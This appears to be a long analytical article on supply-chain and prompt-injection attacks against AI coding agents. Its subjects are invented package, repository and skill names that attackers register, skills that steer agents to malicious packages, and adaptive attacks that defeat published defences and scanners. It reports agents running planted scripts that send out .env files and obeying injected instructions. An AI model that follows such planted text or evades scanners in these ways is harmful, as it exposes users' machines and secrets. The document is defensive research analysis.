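When a model invents a package name in a conversation, the mistake affects one developer, and the model may give a different answer next time. In a skill file, the same mistake reaches every agent that loads the skill. The risk then depends much more on whether the agent's model accepts a false name in its prompt than on how often it invents names itself. The open models that Dasu and colleagues tested usually accepted false names. Correcting the original skill file doesn't correct copies of it. npx prompts for confirmation before it downloads a package,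 but Eriksen expects agents to agree, as he thinks most people would.

### What download counts can show

Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the day he published it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. He says names of this kind normally get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day, from registry mirrors and security scanners, and none afterwards. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill.

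He may be right, but the evidence is only 12 downloads, and the count doesn't identify who made them. A developer who typed the command from the skill file would look the same as an agent, as would a security tool checking packages mentioned on GitHub. One machine could account for several downloads. Eriksen also doesn't say how many other names he used for comparison.

The count can also miss agents. There was no package to download before 14 January, so nobody knows how many agents tried and failed during the previous three months. A download also doesn't prove that the code ran. Eriksen's figures are consistent with the claim that agents were using the skill, but we can't work out from them how many were.

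### The earlier experiment with huggingface-cli

Bar Lanyado had run a larger version of this experiment two years earlier. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes how he asked four models tens of thousands of programming questions. He found that models produced the Python package name `huggingface-cli`, although no such package existed on PyPI. He published an empty package under that name. To estimate how many of its downloads were genuine, he also published a package with a nonsense name, which only scanners were likely to download.

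Lanyado reports more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months, though he doesn't give the count for the nonsense package. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads from December 2023 to March 2024, but says it's unclear whether they resulted from generated code.

His comparison package accounts for scanners but not for people who guessed the name themselves. Hugging Face offers a command called `huggingface-cli`, which developers get by installing the `huggingface_hub` package. Someone who knew the command could easily assume the package had the same name, just as people confuse Pillow with `PIL`.

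By February 2024, GraphTranslator, a research project from the Chinese company Alibaba, included Lanyado's package in its installation instructions. The Register, in a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, describes Alibaba as one of the businesses fooled by AI, but a person may have written the line without help from a model. Either way, the README passed the false name on to everyone who followed it, as Eriksen's skill file did.

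Lanyado showed that models produced the name and that many people installed the package, but not how many installed it because of a model.

### Malicious packages with plausible names

Attackers have published malware under names that a model might invent. The example security companies cite most often is `unused-imports`, a malicious npm package with a name similar to `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, a real add-on for the code checker ESLint. npm has since put the name under a security hold. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting evolution* asserts that models hallucinated the name but offers no evidence.

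Aikido, which also sells protection against such packages, is more careful. Durnas writes in *What is Slopsquatting?* that the company sees malware whose names fit the pattern but "can't prove what the attackers intend with the names". `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas suggests that some came from developers following a model's advice, but also mentions outdated documentation and packages that depend on it.

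The package was part of a campaign described in Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies*. Koi found 126 packages with more than 86,000 downloads in total. If each package drew the 60 to 100 first-day downloads that Eriksen considers normal, mirrors and scanners would account for roughly 7,600 to 12,600 of those downloads, and probably more if the packages had several versions.

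The only code in each package printed a greeting, but its list of dependencies included a web address in place of a version number, so npm fetched a second package from the attacker's server. An install script in the second package collected email addresses and details about the machine and its build system. npm's website listed no dependencies for the first package, and many security scanners didn't follow the address.

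Koi says the attacker chose names that models hallucinate, but it shows no model producing any of them. It also says it found victims who had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but it doesn't identify them or explain how it knows. In each of its three examples, the malicious name is a real package's name without the prefix `eslint-plugin-` or `babel-plugin-`. ESLint and Babel, a tool that converts JavaScript code, both let developers omit these prefixes in configuration files, so a person could make the same mistake without a model.

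Misal and Raj (2026) report 88 more packages in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, published between November 2025 and February 2026. They also call the names slopsquatting, but they say one group was chosen in the hope that developers would leave out the first part of a longer name. Others imitated a company's private packages.

This points to another explanation, dependency confusion. In that attack, someone publishes a package on a public registry under a name that a company uses internally, with a very high version number so that an installer looking for the newest version chooses the public one. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* mentions a package in the campaign with version number 99.0.0. OSV's *MAL-2026-13981*, an entry for a different package that also fetched its contents from a web address, calls such a number characteristic of dependency confusion. The attacker behind the campaign may have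 chosen names in several ways, and some of the names could have come from a model.

The author's purpose is also disputed. After Misal and Raj published their findings, the author told Endor Labs, Misal and Raj's employer, that the packages were security research and that the data would show companies they were vulnerable. Endor Labs softened its wording and said no passwords or keys appeared to have been taken, whereas Koi had described the campaign as stealing them. Endor Labs still objected that the packages collected more than a researcher needed, were never labeled as research, and came from more than 50 disposable accounts.

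None of these reports traces a breach to a package name that a model is known to have invented. Xygeni's history, which runs to July 2026, lists no victim of such a package either. Churilov found malware under names that models suggest, but he couldn't tell whether the attackers got the names from models. To trace a breach to an invented name, an investigator would need evidence that models produced the name before the attacker registered it, and a record of an agent or developer installing the package on a model's suggestion.

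### Checking that the name exists

Eriksen advises people who write skills to check that each package exists and that the expected person or company published it. Checking for existence would have exposed `react-codeshift` in October 2025. The name has passed that check since Eriksen registered it on 14 January 2026, and it would also have passed if an attacker had registered it first. npm also rejects new names that are too similar to existing ones, but Xygeni points out that this rule targets misspellings, and many invented names don't resemble any single package closely enough to trigger it.

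*PackMonitor* checks that a package exists while the model is writing its name. A model writes a name one token at a time, giving every possible next token a score. When *PackMonitor* detects a `pip install` command, it compares the partial name with a list of 706,618 packages on PyPI. It blocks any token that can't lead to a listed name by setting its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. If the list contained only `numpy` and `numexpr`, a model that had written `num` could continue with `py` or `expr` but not with `ber`. The model can end the name only when it matches an entry in full.

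The researchers tested five models with 1,000 generated requests each:

| Model | Invented share of packages, normally | With PackMonitor | Time per answer, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39% | 0% | 1.13 times |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27% | 0% | 1.24 times |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25% | 0% | 1.07 times |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93% | 0% | 1.28 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71% | 0% | 1.08 times |

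The models' scores on a standard coding test didn't change, because the software affects only install commands. The zeros follow from the design, since the software lets a model write only listed package names. The researchers didn't test whether the model chose the right package. A model blocked from writing an unlisted name may write the name of a real package that does something else.

The researchers recommend updating the list regularly so that models can use new packages, but each update also admits any malicious packages that have appeared on PyPI since the last one. The software can also use a hand-picked list.

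The five models are small and date from 2023 and 2024. The test covered only `pip install` commands in chat answers, not lists of requirements, build configurations or agents at work. The method also needs access to the model's internal scores, so customers who use a commercial model over the internet would probably have to wait for the provider to adopt it.

### Judging a package by its record

Another approach is to check a package's registry record. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, built a detector that estimates the probability that a package name in Python code was hallucinated, even if an attacker has since registered it. A name missing from PyPI scores about 0.98. A package registered in the past 180 days scores 0.40 if it has had only one release, 0.30 if it names no author, and 0.25 if its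 description is empty or a single word. If several rules apply, the detector uses the highest score. The researchers set the three scores for recent packages by judgement and intend to adjust them as people check the flagged packages.

They tested the detector on 1,734 programs from six models. In the 1,134 programs written for realistic tasks, every package existed, after accounting for import names that differ from package names. The other 600 programs came from requests that named obscure or imaginary libraries. Across all 1,734, checking the registry for missing names produced 225 flags, and 95.6% of them were correct. The rules about age, author and description added ten more flags, which lowered the share of correct flags to 91.5%.

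All ten flags were for two packages, both recent and with no named author. The study counted these flags as errors because it defined a hallucination as a name missing from PyPI. The researchers don't claim that either package is malicious, so the test doesn't show that the extra rules catch attacks. Both packages scored 0.30, so a build system that blocks anything above 0.5 would let them through. A project could have a person review low-scoring packages, but that person would also see many harmless new ones.

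An attacker can also evade the rules by filling in the author and description, publishing a few releases and waiting six months. Durnas advises asking who published a package and whether that person is a likely maintainer. This check is harder to evade, but it takes more work and is difficult to automate.

### Controls in the package manager

Other controls limit what an installer may download or run, whoever or whatever supplied the name. The simplest is a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package a project uses. ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018) recommends one. In that incident, an attacker logged in to a maintainer's npm account, presumably with a leaked password, and published a malicious version of a real package. A project with a lockfile keeps using the version it already has.

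A lockfile offers less protection when an agent adds a package for the first time, because the installer records the new package in the file. A reviewer can still notice the new entry, and a build server that installs only what the approved lockfile lists won't fetch anything else. But an npx command can download and run a tool that isn't in the project's lockfile, as it would have done with `react-codeshift`.

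Disabling install scripts, as npm 12 does by default, would have stopped the PhantomRaven code from running during installation. It wouldn't stop a malicious package that an agent starts with npx, because npx is designed to run the package's main program. It also wouldn't help once a program imports a malicious library.

With a minimum package age, the installer refuses any version published within, say, the past week. This gives researchers and registries time to find malware before most people can install it. If an attacker had claimed `react-codeshift` on 14 January, agents with this setting would have been safe for that week, but the skill files would have kept sending them to the package afterwards. The delay works only if someone detects the malware in time, and npm still hadn't caught 80 packages that PhantomRaven's author uploaded in September and October 2025 when Koi found the campaign.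 The author could also change what the packages delivered at any time without publishing a new version on npm. In March 2026 the author replaced the data-collecting program on one server with a harmless one, and could have done the reverse just as easily.

An approved mirror is stricter. A company runs its own registry, fills it with packages that someone has checked, and sets its developers' installers to use it, so an agent that asks for `react-codeshift` gets an error even if the name exists on npm. Many company mirrors don't give this protection because they pass on anything the public registry offers. Checking packages also takes staff time, and developers who have to wait for approval will look for ways around it.

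The company also has to block other sources at the network level. Otherwise an agent with a shell can point the installer back at the public registry, and a package like those in PhantomRaven can fetch its contents from an outside server. Even then, a package mirror does not control code that an agent copies directly from GitHub.

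## Invented repository and skill names that lead agents to hostile instructions

Developers often ask an agent to clone a GitHub project, which means copying its files onto their machine, and they usually give only the project's name. The project's address also includes the owner's username, so the agent has to fill that in. Even a popular project may have an owner whose username few people remember. If the agent guesses wrong and an attacker has registered the guessed username, the agent copies the attacker's files.

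Cloning a repository doesn't normally run any of its code, but a coding agent often then reads the project's README and instruction files. An invented name can therefore lead the agent to an indirect prompt injection. Aya Spira and colleagues call this HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, published in July 2026. They think an attacker could use it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, but they didn't build one.

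Hostile instructions on an obscure web page reach few agents, and popular pages are hard to break into. With HalluSquatting, an attacker doesn't need access to a popular project, because agents looking for it sometimes go to the wrong account on their own.

### How often models name the wrong owner

The researchers first tested models without any tools. They asked six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command to clone each of 15 projects, and repeated each question 100 times. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's list of trending repositories. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018 and had more than 180,000 stars each (users star projects they like, so the count roughly measures popularity).

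The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects, compared with 0.9% for the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner. On the recent projects, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest error rate, 72.3%, and both Gemini 2.5 models were wrong every time.

The researchers attribute the gap to training data, because the models were right only about projects that existed before their training data ended. But each older project also had more than three times as many stars as any recent one, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of age and popularity. The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, who would choose a new project that many people want to try.

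Most of the wrong answers were useless to an attacker because they named an account that already belonged to someone else or had a placeholder where the username should be. Of the answers about recent projects, 27% (1,602 of 6,000) named a nonexistent account that anyone could register. The share ranged from 2.8% to 58%, depending on the project. Many of these answers repeated the project's name as the owner's name. All six models did this, so an attacker could predict some of the names without querying a model, and GitHub could do the same to reserve them.

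### What a search changes

Coding agents can search the web before they clone a project. In one experiment, researchers gave Cursor's command-line agent 1,500 requests, using three models, five projects and up to nine wordings. The agent produced 1,381 usable addresses.

| | Right owner | Wrong owner |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Agent didn't search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

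The agent decided when to search, so it might have searched mostly for projects that were easier to find. That can't explain much of the difference, because models without tools were also nearly always wrong about recent projects.

Whether the agent searched depended on the model and the wording, in ways that are hard for a developer to predict. The next table shows averages across the five projects, where X stands for the project's name.

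| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "clone X" | Searched 99%, wrong 12% | Searched 21%, wrong 79% |
| "I need to clone X" | Searched 95%, wrong 13% | Searched 53%, wrong 49% |
| "print a shell command to clone X" | Searched 2%, wrong 98% | Searched 49%, wrong 50% |

Gemini's errors on the first request came almost entirely from one project that shares its name with another, a confusion that searching didn't resolve.

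Error rates also depended on the product running the model and on its version. Google's Gemini CLI searched in only about 15% of runs, and 82% of the addresses it produced were wrong. In Cursor's agent, four of six models searched most of the time and got between 1.5% and 8% of addresses wrong. With the same model and project, Cursor's January 2026 version was wrong in 65% to 75% of runs. The April version was wrong 5.6% of the time when asked to clone the project, but 90% of the time when asked to print the command.

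The researchers recommend that agent makers require a search before every fetch and build this rule into the tool that fetches repositories. The model then couldn't skip the search, however the developer worded the request.

### From a wrong address to a running script

The abstract of *Beware of Agentic Botnets* gives a hallucination rate of "up to 85%" for cloning repositories, which seems to conflict with the 92.4%. The paper never derives the 85%. The closest match is a later test in which Cursor's command-line agent fetched a repository that the researchers controlled in 17 of 20 attempts, or 85%. If that is the source, the two figures measure different things. The 92.4% is the share of answers from models without tools that named any wrong owner, whether or not an attacker could register the account, while the later test measured how often a finished product that could search the web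 fetched one particular false repository. 85% also isn't the maximum in that test, because another coding product, Windsurf, fetched the repository all 20 times.

For this test, the researchers chose a popular program that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices. They registered the owner name that models most often invented for it. They then asked six coding products to clone the program, with 20 trials per test, and recorded whether each product fetched the false repository and whether it then ran a script planted there.

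The overall success rate is the fraction of trials in which the agent fetched the repository, multiplied by the fraction of those trials in which it ran the script. Cursor fetched the repository in 7 of 20 trials and ran the script in 5 of those 7, so its rate is 7/20 × 5/7 = 25%. Windsurf fetched it in all 20 trials and ran the script in 13, so its rate is 20/20 × 13/20 = 65%.

| Product | Model | Fetched the repository | Ran the script after fetching | Overall |
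|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7/20 | 5/7 | 25% |
| Cursor's command-line agent | Grok Code | 17/20 | 6/17 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10/20 | 4/10 | 20% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20/20 | 13/20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7/20 | 7/7 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11/20 | 9/11 | 45% |

The paper gives Cline's second fraction as 9/20, but the overall rate of 45% is correct only if the nine successes were among the 11 trials in which Cline fetched the repository.

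Copilot Chat fetched the false repository in about a third of trials and ran the script every time it did. Cursor's command-line agent nearly always fetched the repository but usually didn't run the script.

The script collected the machine's `.env` files and sent them to a server, which received the fake keys the researchers had planted in them. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the README and acted on it without further prompting, while Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat first needed an ordinary follow-up, such as a question about how to run the program. In separate tests, planted instructions for the agent to misuse its own tools, for example by sending out a summary of the conversation, worked in 20% of trials on Cursor and 35% on Gemini CLI. Some of these instructions were crude and openly addressed AI agents, yet no product refused them because of their content.

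With 20 trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from about 11% to 47% for Cursor's 25% and from about 43% to 82% for Windsurf's 65%. Each product in the table also used a different model, most of them from 2025. The Cursor update shows how quickly such results can go out of date.

The choice of project probably raised the rates. When the six models answered without tools, an average of 57% of their answers gave the address that the researchers registered. For the ten other recent projects, the most common answer never accounted for more than about 35% of answers. An attacker with one account targeting a typical trending project would therefore catch fewer requests.

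The paper also gives two accounts of where the hostile files were. One passage says the researchers briefly put them in the public repository, and another says they added them only to copies already on their own machine. Either way, the test can't show how quickly GitHub would have removed such a repository.

Most of the companies the researchers contacted saw the problem as someone else's. GitHub replied that people may create repositories under any available name and that the risk comes from how agents behave. Cursor said its reward programme excludes prompt injection. Anthropic pointed out that the tested products belong to other companies. Google opened a bug report, and Cline said it would consider warnings or guardrails.

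The researchers suggest that GitHub could stop people from reusing an existing repository's name under another owner. This would disrupt ordinary work, because a fork usually keeps the name of the original. They also suggest registering the false names agents are likely to invent and redirecting them to the real project, which would be much less disruptive.

### Real skills under the wrong name

The same team tested ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills for OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. When a user asks OpenClaw to install a skill by name, OpenClaw turns the request into the skill's ClawHub identifier.

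OpenClaw gets skill names wrong in two ways. Sometimes it drops a word from the name, most often the word "skill" itself. In other cases, the title that ClawHub displays differs from the skill's identifier, and OpenClaw builds a new identifier from the title. An attacker can register the resulting identifier if nobody else has. Across four models, 38 of 40 attempts to install the marketplace's second most downloaded skill would have installed an attacker's skill instead if the attacker had registered one such name.

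The researchers found a likely reason that models drop the word "skill". OpenClaw adds ClawHub's installation guide to the prompt, and the word appears so often in the guide that models seem to treat it as filler. When the researchers gave six models the guide and asked what command an assistant should run, 48 of 60 answers dropped the word. After they replaced the word in the guide, 17 of 60 did. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped it in all ten runs both times, but ClawHub could reduce the risk for the other models by editing one file.

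In 140 trials with 14 skills, OpenClaw chose an unregistered identifier 127 times, or 90.7%. The rate for ClawHub as a whole is probably lower, because the researchers picked skills whose names were likely to cause these mistakes. Searching didn't always help, because for three skills with Chinese documentation, a search for the English title didn't return the real skill in the first ten results.

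Agents obeyed an installed skill more readily than a cloned repository. In a skill kept on their own machine, the researchers hid code that gave an attacker control of the terminal. The attack worked in 44 of 50 trials across three assistants and several models. All six failures came from GPT-5.4, the only model that read the skill's scripts in full before running them. In another test, the assistant ZeroClaw blocked the program that the skill used to send data out, but the data left through the user's web browser instead.

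ClawHub accepted that wrongly resolved names are a risk and said it was considering reserving some of them. It also said its automated reviews block malicious releases. The researchers didn't test those reviews, but they cite Koi Security's count of 824 malicious skills on the marketplace. NanoClaw, another of the assistants, runs each agent in a container. Its makers replied that the attack had stayed inside the container, which they regard as evidence that the design works.

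### Skills that nobody has published

The users in the ClawHub tests asked for real skills, but many developers ask an agent which skill they need, and the agent may recommend one that doesn't exist. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested four models and eight agents with 15,000 questions. Of these, 5,000 came from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News, and each of the other 10,000 described a published skill and asked for its name. The researchers counted a name as invented if they found it neither in their index of known skills nor in any skill file on GitHub.

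Between 6.5% and 62.0% of the distinct names that each system recommended were invented. The average was 29.4% for the descriptions of real skills and 43.1% for the forum questions, many of which no published skill could answer.

These percentages count each distinct name once, so they can differ from the share of recommendations that are false. Suppose an agent recommends one real skill 90 times and ten invented skills once each. Ten of its 11 names are false, or 91%, but only 10 of its 100 recommendations are. Claude Code also named no skill for 90.9% of questions, and GPT-5.4-mini, which had the lowest rate of invented names, named none for 52.5%.

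Web search helped much less with skill names than with repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could search and had instructions to do so when unsure, yet 49.4% of the skill names it gave were invented. A search for a popular GitHub project usually finds its address. But invented skill names often describe a task or borrow the name of a familiar product, so a search for them returns many pages whether or not anyone has published a skill under that name.

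The false names recur, as invented package names do. Seven of the systems answered 500 of the questions ten times each. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, its most frequent invention for that question appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten answers, while open models repeated theirs only 1.5 to 2 times. Twenty-five names accounted for 63% of Sonnet's false recommendations. But these came from the same 500 questions, and an attacker would need many more names to cover the questions the public asks.

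Some of the study's totals are inconsistent. It reports 5,669 different invented names, only 410 of which came from more than one system. But in its results table, the counts of invented names for four of the systems add up to more than 11,600, which is impossible if so few were shared. The smaller total may come from a stricter check, but the paper doesn't explain the difference, so its figures on how many names systems share are doubtful.

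The researchers also published a harmless skill under a name that Claude Code kept inventing. They then asked the question that had produced the name and told Claude Code to install its recommendation. It found the new skill on GitHub and installed it. This shows that publishing a skill under an invented name can get it installed, though they tested only one name and explicitly told the agent to install the skill it recommended.

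### Why a list of real skills is only part of a fix

Yuan and colleagues tried several defences on four open models. The most effective was to search a catalogue of real skills, add the ten closest matches to the prompt, and tell the model to choose only from those. This cut the average share of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%. Asking the models to remove any name they couldn't verify cut it only to 33.2%, mainly because the models answered fewer questions. In a separate test, seven models scored 51% at telling real names from ones they had invented, where guessing would score 50%.

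Another defence accepted a name only if two systems produced it independently. This removed 92.8% of invented names, but also more than half of the real ones.

Adding the catalogue of real names to the prompt raised the average share of correct answers from an already low 10% or so to about 14%. The two weaker models named the right skill more often than before, and the two stronger ones less often. These results don't support the abstract's claim that adding the names "crippled the agent's usefulness".

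The researchers propose that agents should recommend a skill only if they can trace its name to a file in an authenticated index. They also want registries to reserve the names that models keep inventing. As with lists of packages, this helps only if someone checks the publishers.

A name alone may not identify a skill. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a finding that 46.3% of the listings in one marketplace shared a name with another listing after normalisation, which typically removes differences such as capitalisation. A safe lookup would therefore have to match the publisher as well as the name.

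### Skills that steer an agent to the attacker's package

Conversely, an attacker can use a skill to make an agent choose a harmful package. `react-codeshift` got into skill files by accident, but *Trust Me, Import This* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone could plant a package name deliberately, an attack it calls Dependency Steering.

The attacker publishes a package, along with a skill that appears to offer ordinary programming advice. Once a developer enables the skill, the agent follows it in later tasks. For example, if the developer asks for a program that downloads web pages, the agent would use the attacker's package instead of a well-known one. Nothing in the developer's request is hostile, and the attacker doesn't need to predict which names a model will invent.

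The researchers made up a package name similar to `requests`, a popular Python library for fetching web pages. They first wrote skills that simply recommended the package. For a stronger version, they had another language model write an addition to a skill in the style of a company's security policy and refine it based on which approaches had worked. They counted an attempt as successful if the package appeared in the generated code's imports, install commands or dependency list.

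| Model | Plain recommendation | Refined skill | Refined skill, Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 66.7% | 89.7% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 61.3% | 93.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 87.5% | 100% | 62.1% |

The first two columns of results come from programming tasks written by a language model. The attack worked much less often on questions from Stack Overflow. Some percentages suggest that some test sets had only about 30 prompts. The researchers tested open models rather than commercial agents, and they measured whether a model chose the package, not whether anyone installed it.

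In the main experiments, the refined skills could name the package openly because the researchers had switched off the parts of their scoring that rewarded stealth. Light disguises, such as splitting the name into pieces, reduced success only slightly, but removing the name or obscuring it heavily cut the success rate to zero. A reviewer could therefore look for these attacks by listing every package that a skill mentions and checking who published it, though a simple text search would miss a name split into pieces.

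The researchers ran seven setups of existing scanners on the skills, some with fixed rules and others with language models. Five found nothing, one rated the skills low risk, and one, from the security company Snyk, identified them as malicious. SandyClaw, a commercial service that runs a skill in an isolated environment and records its behaviour, also detected them.

The researchers then used the reasons for detection to revise a skill written for the 7B Qwen model. Snyk's tool no longer flagged it, and SandyClaw downgraded it from malicious to suspicious, but the skill's success rate fell from 89.7% to 65.5%. A scanner that attackers can try out may therefore make an attack harder without preventing it.

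### Skills that name no package

In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote skills that encourage a model to be imaginative and thorough when it writes code. The skills don't name any package, but they lead the model to invent more package names, which the attacker can then register.

The 32B Qwen model included at least one invented package in 3.53% of its answers with an ordinary skill and in 57.76% with a manipulated one. A skill that the researchers had optimised on this model also raised GPT-5's rate from 1.28% to 29.29%, but Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose only from 16.43% to 17.74%.

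Encouraging creativity accounted for most of the effect. It produced a rate of 44.60% on its own, while asking only for completeness left the rate almost unchanged at 3.57%. Invented names also repeated more often under the manipulated skill, which helps an attacker decide which ones to register. Distinct names made up 73.7% of the inventions under the ordinary skill and 54.4% under the manipulated one.

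The researchers acknowledge that some of the skills with the largest effect contained unnatural or overly aggressive wording, which made them less innocent than the paper's title suggests. When they had a model rewrite a skill to read naturally, the rate rose only from 3.53% to 8.26%.

Of six scanner setups, only Snyk's detected the stronger versions, and the researchers got past it by including it in the optimisation, which lowered the rate to 42.42%. Another scanner rated the original, harmless skill high risk and the manipulated ones low risk.

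Hsu and colleagues conclude that auditors should test how a skill changes an agent's behaviour as well as read its text. A marketplace could, for example, give an agent the same programming tasks with and without the skill and count the invented packages. About ten tasks in each group would usually be enough to detect an increase from 3.5% to 58%. An attacker who settles for a smaller effect is much harder to catch. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase from 3.5% to 8.3% at the usual 5% significance level, the marketplace would need nearly 400 tasks in each group.

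The researchers also recommend checking packages before the agent installs them and limiting the agent to an approved list. Such a list would stop both attacks even if nobody noticed anything wrong with the skill. It wouldn't stop a skill that includes its own script, as the one in the OpenClaw tests did.

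## Why system prompts, filters and approvals do not hold: the tests of defences

Snyk's scanner flagged a skill that steered agents to an attacker's package, but stopped flagging it after the researchers used the scanner's verdicts to revise the skill. Defences against prompt injection tend to fail in the same way. Developers can add warnings to the system prompt, train the model to resist hostile text, filter what it reads, or require approval for its commands. These measures can do well against attacks written in advance, but most do much worse when an attacker can see the result and try again.

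### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test runs a ready-made list of attacks, often ones that worked on earlier models, and counts how many succeed. It is easy to run and repeat, but a defence may do well only because its designers built it around similar attacks. An adaptive attacker tries some text, observes how the defended model responds and changes the text accordingly.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers on most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12.

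Their attacks all repeatedly propose hostile text, score how close it came to working, and use the best candidates to write the next ones. With reinforcement learning, the scores train an attacking model. In the search method, which the researchers used against most of the agent defences, a language model rewrites earlier attempts based on their results. The search had up to 800 attempts per scenario and access to the target's answers and tool calls, as well as the verdict and confidence score of any filter the target had.

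### Twelve defences of four types

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks trusted text with delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a protective prompt generated by an optimisation program. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that classify text as safe or hostile. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

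The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a simulated office where an agent handles email, chat messages and travel bookings. The table shows attack success rates for seven of them, and its last column gives the share of users' tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
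|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped every fixed attack on Gemini but only a minority of the adaptive ones. The fixed test was even more misleading for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked on it, even without a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios.

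PIGuard protected the agent best on Gemini, but it roughly halved the number of tasks the agent completed, because such filters also flag harmless text. PromptGuard barely reduced the agent's usefulness or its vulnerability to attack.

Among changes to the prompt, Spotlighting worked best on GPT-5 Mini, where it cut the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. The researchers believe a larger search would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't run one. Defences can also slow an attacker down. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it typically needed 13 attempts with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard.

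AgentDojo's fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a specially trained Llama model. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. On other benchmarks, adaptive attacks beat StruQ, Data Sentinel and Circuit Breakers in every test, and RPO in 98% of tests. Circuit Breakers and RPO mainly defend against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model.

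The MELON defence depends on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON infers that the call came from the outside text. On a Llama model, the search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios without any information about how it worked. When the researchers gave the attacking model that information, it found text that caused the harmful action only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

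None of these tests involved a coding agent, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the results don't rank all 12. The tests are less realistic for a filter that a company keeps to itself, because a real attacker rarely sees its confidence score. But anyone can install Claude Code or Codex, rehearse an attack privately, as Khan did with his own copy of Cline's repository, and then use only the version that works against the victim.

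### People against the same defences

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed text into a web page, which inserted it into something the agent would read, and then watched what the agent did. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

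Most submissions failed, but participants still found 69 attacks that worked against MELON, where the success rate per submission ranged from 0.0% to 2.4% depending on the model. A defence can therefore stop about 98% of attempts and still fail against a persistent group.

### Rates for newer agents

Later studies have tested newer models and actual coding agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a larger public competition, in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The scenarios included coding, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Gray Swan, a security company, now holds such competitions regularly, including a round in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

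In *AutoRedClaw*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write attacks and the files and web pages needed to run them, then assembled 330 cases into a benchmark called RedClaw-Bench. Thirty of these are standard indirect injections, which aim to make the agent act in the same session. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers many more runs on a single product. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) reports results for Claude Code with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, against attacks the researchers wrote.

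| Agent or model | Study | Tests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | Li and colleagues | 30 | 23.3% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Li and colleagues | 30 | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* | Part of 272,000 | 8.5%, the highest of 13 models |
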